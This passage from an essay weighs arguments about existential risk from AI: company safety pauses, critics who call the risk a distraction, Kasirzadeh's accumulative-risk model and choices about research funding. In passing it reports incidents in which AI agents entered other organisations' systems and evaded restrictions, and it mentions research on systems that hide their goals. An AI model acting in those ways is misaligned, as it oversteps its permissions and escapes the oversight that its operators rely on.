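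The pauses didn't obviously cost OpenAI much money. The Business Times put its annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August, and if the September estimate of nearly $70 billion is correct, revenue kept growing. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between the pauses and was looking for new investors soon afterwards. A cynic could also cite Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

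The pauses are also poor evidence of what the companies think about extinction. Most followed incidents in which agents had entered other organisations' systems or evaded restrictions, and a company would have reason to pause after such an incident even if it cared only about its reputation. The pauses show that the companies will sometimes put caution before speed. Advertising alone would not explain this, but fear of lawsuits, regulators or losing customers could explain it as well as fear of extinction could. A long pause that followed no incident, while a rival pulled ahead, would be much better evidence of sincerity.

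People with less to gain have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Bengio, an academic, is among the best-known voices on the subject. NDTV reported in September 2026 that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested and was warning that AI could kill everyone. Other recently departed employees spoke to the New York City Council in October. A wish to sell AI therefore can't be the whole explanation for the warnings, though people can be sincere and still be wrong.

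Companies can also profit from the opposite message. In 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that present problems with AI deserved full attention and expressed scepticism about speculative predictions. If a financial interest discredits a claim, it discredits Clegg's as much as any warning from OpenAI. It is better to check companies' claims about both kinds of harm against evidence they did not produce than to dismiss the claims because of those interests.

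Some critics think the interests involved extend beyond the companies. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that institutes close to the industry help it to spread speculation, and that scholars of existential risk would rather think about AI than about "calamities that abound in factual data". He also objects to Bostrom's early definition of existential risk, which included a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. On that definition, a fair and sustainable society that stopped inventing things would count as an existential catastrophe alongside a nuclear holocaust. This objection is strong, because many people would be happy to live in such a society. But it does not affect the worry about extinction, which people can share without being technological optimists.

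*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the story of existential risk an ideological distraction from surveillance, concentrated power and a financial bubble. It claims that the public has come to accept present harms as an unavoidable part of averting an apocalypse. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants were as worried about misinformation and lost jobs after reading headlines about the apocalypse as they were before. The argument about concentrated power is stronger, though it supports regulating AI companies, which many people who fear extinction also want.

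### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Bareis and colleagues also criticise the research itself. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which any future AI depends. The papers mostly treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than to futures policymakers should prioritise. They searched the databases in September 2024, before the agent incidents, and acknowledge that their method misses work published elsewhere. Even if the arguments in these papers are weak, the danger might still be real.

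Their complaint doesn't apply to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024), which puts economics and politics at the centre. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which a superintelligence abruptly ends or cripples humanity, from accumulative existential risk. In the second type, many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to cope until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this with climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

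Her account has four stages. First, a small disturbance occurs, such as a fault in one widely used model. It then spreads through the systems that depend on that model. The effects amplify one another, for example when one AI system treats another's errors as facts. Finally, the whole network passes a threshold and changes suddenly, like a glass that shatters under slowly increasing pressure.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design new pathogens. Governments watch their citizens, who resist, and the resistance leads to more surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, since a government that nobody trusts can't easily manage mass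 unemployment or an epidemic.

The idea depends on damage outrunning repair, which a simple sum makes clear:

resilience next year = resilience this year − damage + repair

Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, and each year AI destroys 8 and people restore 5. After 20 years it has 40 left, so a shock of 50 units, which it would have survived at the start, destroys it. If people restored 8 units a year, it would survive the same shock. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a defender of accumulative risk has to establish both that people won't repair the damage as fast as it occurs and that they couldn't rebuild after a collapse. The second claim is harder to establish, because societies have recovered from terrible wars and plagues.

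Experts treat some present harms as potentially catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists present harms and existential risks together. On average, respondents put the likelihood of catastrophe from false beliefs, a standard example of a present harm, at 12.8%. The figure is an estimate based on judgement, and a catastrophe need not be existential.

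Floridi should agree with much of this. Accumulative risk requires no superintelligence and no machine that understands anything, and his tasks on autonomy and shared benefits would directly reduce it. But if Kasirzadeh is right, Floridi can't call existential risk a distraction from those tasks, because they partly address it. Donors still have to choose between some existential risk research and work on present harms, since studying whether a highly capable system might hide its goals does little for someone refused a loan by a biased program.

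### When the choice depends on the size of the risk

Someone could answer that only the tasks need funding. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct such an argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. On this argument, AI can't threaten humanity unless people are reckless, ignorant or malicious. There are good reasons to reduce these failings anyway, so there is little need for separate research on machines that take over. The argument is close to Floridi's view that humanity is the problem.

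The first premise is true if "frailty" includes every failure to foresee or coordinate, but then it is too broad to guide action. To find out which failings matter, people have to examine the disasters those failings might lead to. For example, a company that wants to avoid giving an agent too much freedom needs to know what the agent might do with it, which is a subject of research on loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues add that people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence, whereas the makers of most technologies can learn from accidents.

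How much funding such research deserves depends on how likely the disaster is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which questions leading arguments for existential risk from AI, notes that such doubts make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive by comparison. That is true, but it means the charge of distraction adds little to Floridi's argument that superintelligence is utterly implausible. On the figures assumed earlier, research to prevent extinction is well worth its cost if the chance of extinction is one in a hundred, but at one in a billion it would be a waste of money even if the world had no other problems.

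Agar and Vilaça's version avoids this dependence because they accept that the danger is possible and object only to its getting more than its share of worry. Deciding that share would require comparing what the next million dollars would achieve if spent on each problem. The first researchers to study a neglected danger may each discover far more than the thousandth, so the comparison could favour existential risk in one decade and clean water in the next.
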